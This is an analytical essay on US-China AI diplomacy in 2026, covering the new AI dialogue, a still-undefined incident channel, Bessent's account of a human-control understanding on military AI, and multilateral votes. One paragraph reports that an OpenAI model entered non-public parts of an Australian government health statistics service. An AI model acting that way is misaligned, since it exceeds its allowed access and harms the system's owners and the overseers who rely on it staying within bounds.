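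Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place in September during the regular trade consultations, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

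The officials who discuss runaway AI models are also negotiating tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt those talks.

After Xi's visit, each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its main passage on AI. The Chinese wording below comes from the English summary in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

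| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The leaders "agreed to establish" them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
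| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Who runs the channel | Not named | Not named |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two lists differ mainly in their name for the technology, and slightly on whether the dialogue already exists. Chinese officials have kept the term "artificial intelligence." Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used it three days after Xi's visit ended, when he said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua.

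The White House's channel would cover none of the AI incidents so far if "superintelligence" meant what researchers mean by it. The administration uses the word for AI in general, so the difference does no harm yet. But two governments that wanted to hold each other to a limit would need a definition that meant the same in both languages.

In May, Bessent announced a plan for a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state groups, but Xinhua's list of the September outcomes does not include one. The closest thing is a remark by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, who said that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

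Separately, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This could matter for AI, since an accident involving an autonomous weapon would first be a military crisis, but Xinhua's summary doesn't link the memorandum to AI.

### What would count as an incident?

Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports. The leaders accepted the idea without defining it. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the system, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

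In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's machines and could not have known whether American intelligence was behind it. A quick message from Washington might have prevented retaliation, but nothing in the September texts would have required Washington to send one.

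Beijing would also have had to believe the message. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident too, so a warning needs evidence, such as records of what the model did. Those records could reveal how the model works and how its developer monitors it. And a government can only pass on what it knows, so it depends on companies to report their failures promptly.

Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that would carry only technical information. Officials would use it regularly between emergencies so that it would work when they needed it. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. Clearly hostile acts by a state would go through other channels.

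That last rule works once everyone knows what happened, but in the first hours they may not. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack during this period. The channel would therefore have to accept warnings before anyone had determined who was responsible.

China seems to want something stricter. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the negotiations and sets out three topics for November:

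- a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a major one;
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report;
- a wider framework that gives China a full part in discussions of AI and lets more countries be heard.

The second topic is sensible and has a precedent, though the post may be meant to put pressure on Washington. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to report any nuclear accident that may send dangerous radiation across a border, with details including the time, place and likely cause. The United States and China both joined. An AI version could require notice when a model leaves the systems it is allowed to use and reaches computers in the other country.

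A radiation release is easier to define than an AI incident, and other countries can detect it with their own instruments. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident. A government that hid an AI incident would be less likely to be caught.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

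- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These rules differ in that the first would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the third would let a commander launch a thousand such drones without supervising them afterward, because a human was involved in the launch. Bessent also didn't explain what makes an operation major, or whether being involved means giving the order or only watching a screen.

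China's account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own appeal and mentions neither an agreement nor military AI. Chinese officials may have left the understanding out, or Xi may have spoken in general terms that Bessent took as a commitment.

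Neither government appears to have published a joint text, which could settle the matter. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The leaders did approve a different text in Shenzhen, together with Vladimir Putin. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. None of the declaration's four points mentions AI, though it would have been a natural place to restate the Lima pledge and bring Russia into it. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

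Both sides published the Lima pledge of 2024, so it is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding of 2026, which so far rests on one official's remarks in a television interview. If the Shenzhen understanding is real, it is much broader, because it covers more than nuclear weapons.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

Neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue met. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying on 10 November that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that "we don't have anything to announce on it".

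Bessent sounded more hopeful the same day. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November there was still no separate date.

The November round may have been delayed, or officials may have met without publicity. The governments may also count the technical conversations or the leaders' own meeting as that round. In any case, the governments have published no definition of an incident, no common scale of risks and no testing method. China's foreign ministry described no agreed safety mechanism in its account of Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

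### Declarations, votes and a Chinese organisation

The two governments also meet in larger groups, where Washington has become steadily less willing to sign joint declarations. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained broad principles but no caps. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry.

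China has been the more reluctant of the two on military AI, at least until recently. Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have each hosted a summit on the subject. None of the resulting texts is binding:

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

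The Seoul text called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it but affirmed the same principle with Biden two months later, so Beijing apparently had little objection to the principle. It may have preferred to settle the matter directly with Washington, or disliked something else in the long document.

The United States has made a similar retreat at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one drafted by the United States and the other by China, and each country supported the other's. The United States voted for a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons in 2023 but against a later one in 2025. China abstained both times.

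In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly forum for governments. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the forum as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons. The forum cannot make rules. Even so, when the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's forty members, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the forum was still advancing.

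The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the day Xi's visit to Washington began. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the ambassadors on the risks, according to ABC News. The briefing did not commit any country to anything. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it could impose limits on AI only if both had already agreed.

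China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it wants to base in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to coordinate rules and help developing countries build and use AI. Chinese officials present it as a way to stop a few countries and companies from keeping AI to themselves. It would also give Beijing a leading role in writing standards, and perhaps more customers for Chinese models. As proposed, it would have no power to cap anyone's models or chips.

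Trump's officials have rejected global governance of AI. Three days after Xi's September visit ended, Stan quoted Kratsios, the White House science director, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Washington has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. Xi, by contrast, argued for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July.

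This American objection does not apply to the bilateral talks, where no third country has a vote, but it conflicts with the third topic on the Chinese agenda for November, which would bring in more countries.

### What governments have accepted

Sorted by type, the results look like this:

| Type of agreement | Between the two governments | With other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Geneva in 2024, the new dialogue in 2026 | The UN forum, over growing American objections |
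| Warnings | The incident channel, still undefined | No AI counterpart to the nuclear accident convention |
| Rules on use | Human control over nuclear use; military AI, by Bessent's account | The military AI summits, with shrinking support from both |
| Caps on capability or compute | None | None |

The measures Washington and Beijing have accepted don't limit what either country can build. Talks take up officials' time, and warnings require giving up a little secrecy. The two governments have accepted rules on use where those rules forbid something neither wanted to do anyway, such as letting a machine start a nuclear war.

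Further agreements would quickly require both governments to give up more. A strict version of Bessent's military rule would restrict autonomous drones, which both armed forces are developing. A cap on training would deprive both governments of models they hope to use. The first difficult negotiation may therefore come before anyone discusses caps, when the two sides have to write down which military decisions need a human.

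Bessent avoided this conflict when he told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American developers needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He is right that a country can compete and still keep humans in command, but an agreement that doesn't cover competition can't slow it.

### First steps or substitutes?

Many specialists on the two countries defend small steps as the way to larger ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both governments meet often to share what they know about assessing models, and advises against treating this dialogue as a negotiation. Red lines and restrictions on releases might follow, but only after the two sides had regained a minimum of trust. Export controls would stay in separate talks.

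Part of this argument holds even if the two governments don't trust each other. They can't limit dangerous capabilities until they agree on which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them. Completing even the first item on the Chinese agenda, a common scale of risks, would give them something any later limit would need.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed dangerous encounters at sea and in the air since 1998. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something from them.

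China cancelled those maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a favour that it can withdraw, so it could stop answering on the AI channel when the two sides most need it. Using the channel routinely, as Logogram recommends, would help somewhat, because officials find it harder to ignore a counterpart they have spoken to recently.

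The opposing view is that the talks serve as a substitute for limits. Leaders asked what they are doing about dangerous AI can point to a dialogue and a hotline, which reduces the pressure to do more. American officials' statements give this view some support. In September Trump accepted the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Kratsios then ruled out letting dialogue grow into global governance. He didn't rule out a bilateral limit, but neither he nor Bessent has described the talks as a route to one.

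The gradual approach also has little time to work. The two governments took two years and four months after Geneva to hold a second official session. Amodei thinks a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year. If he is even roughly right, trust that takes a decade to build will come too late for the first serious dangers.

Cold War history gives some support to each side. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline and in August to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The smaller step came first, but the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 probably led to the hotline and did more than the hotline to bring about the treaty. On that reading, Washington and Beijing will accept limits on AI when something scares them enough, and the present talks are useful because officials who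 already know each other could then act faster.

An incident channel is worth having whichever view is right, because it could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. But it should not count as progress towards limits until officials have at least named the people who answer the calls, listed the incidents they must report and set a deadline in hours. Those details would be easy to settle, and Trump and Xi will have another chance to do so in December if they meet as expected at the G20 summit in Miami.
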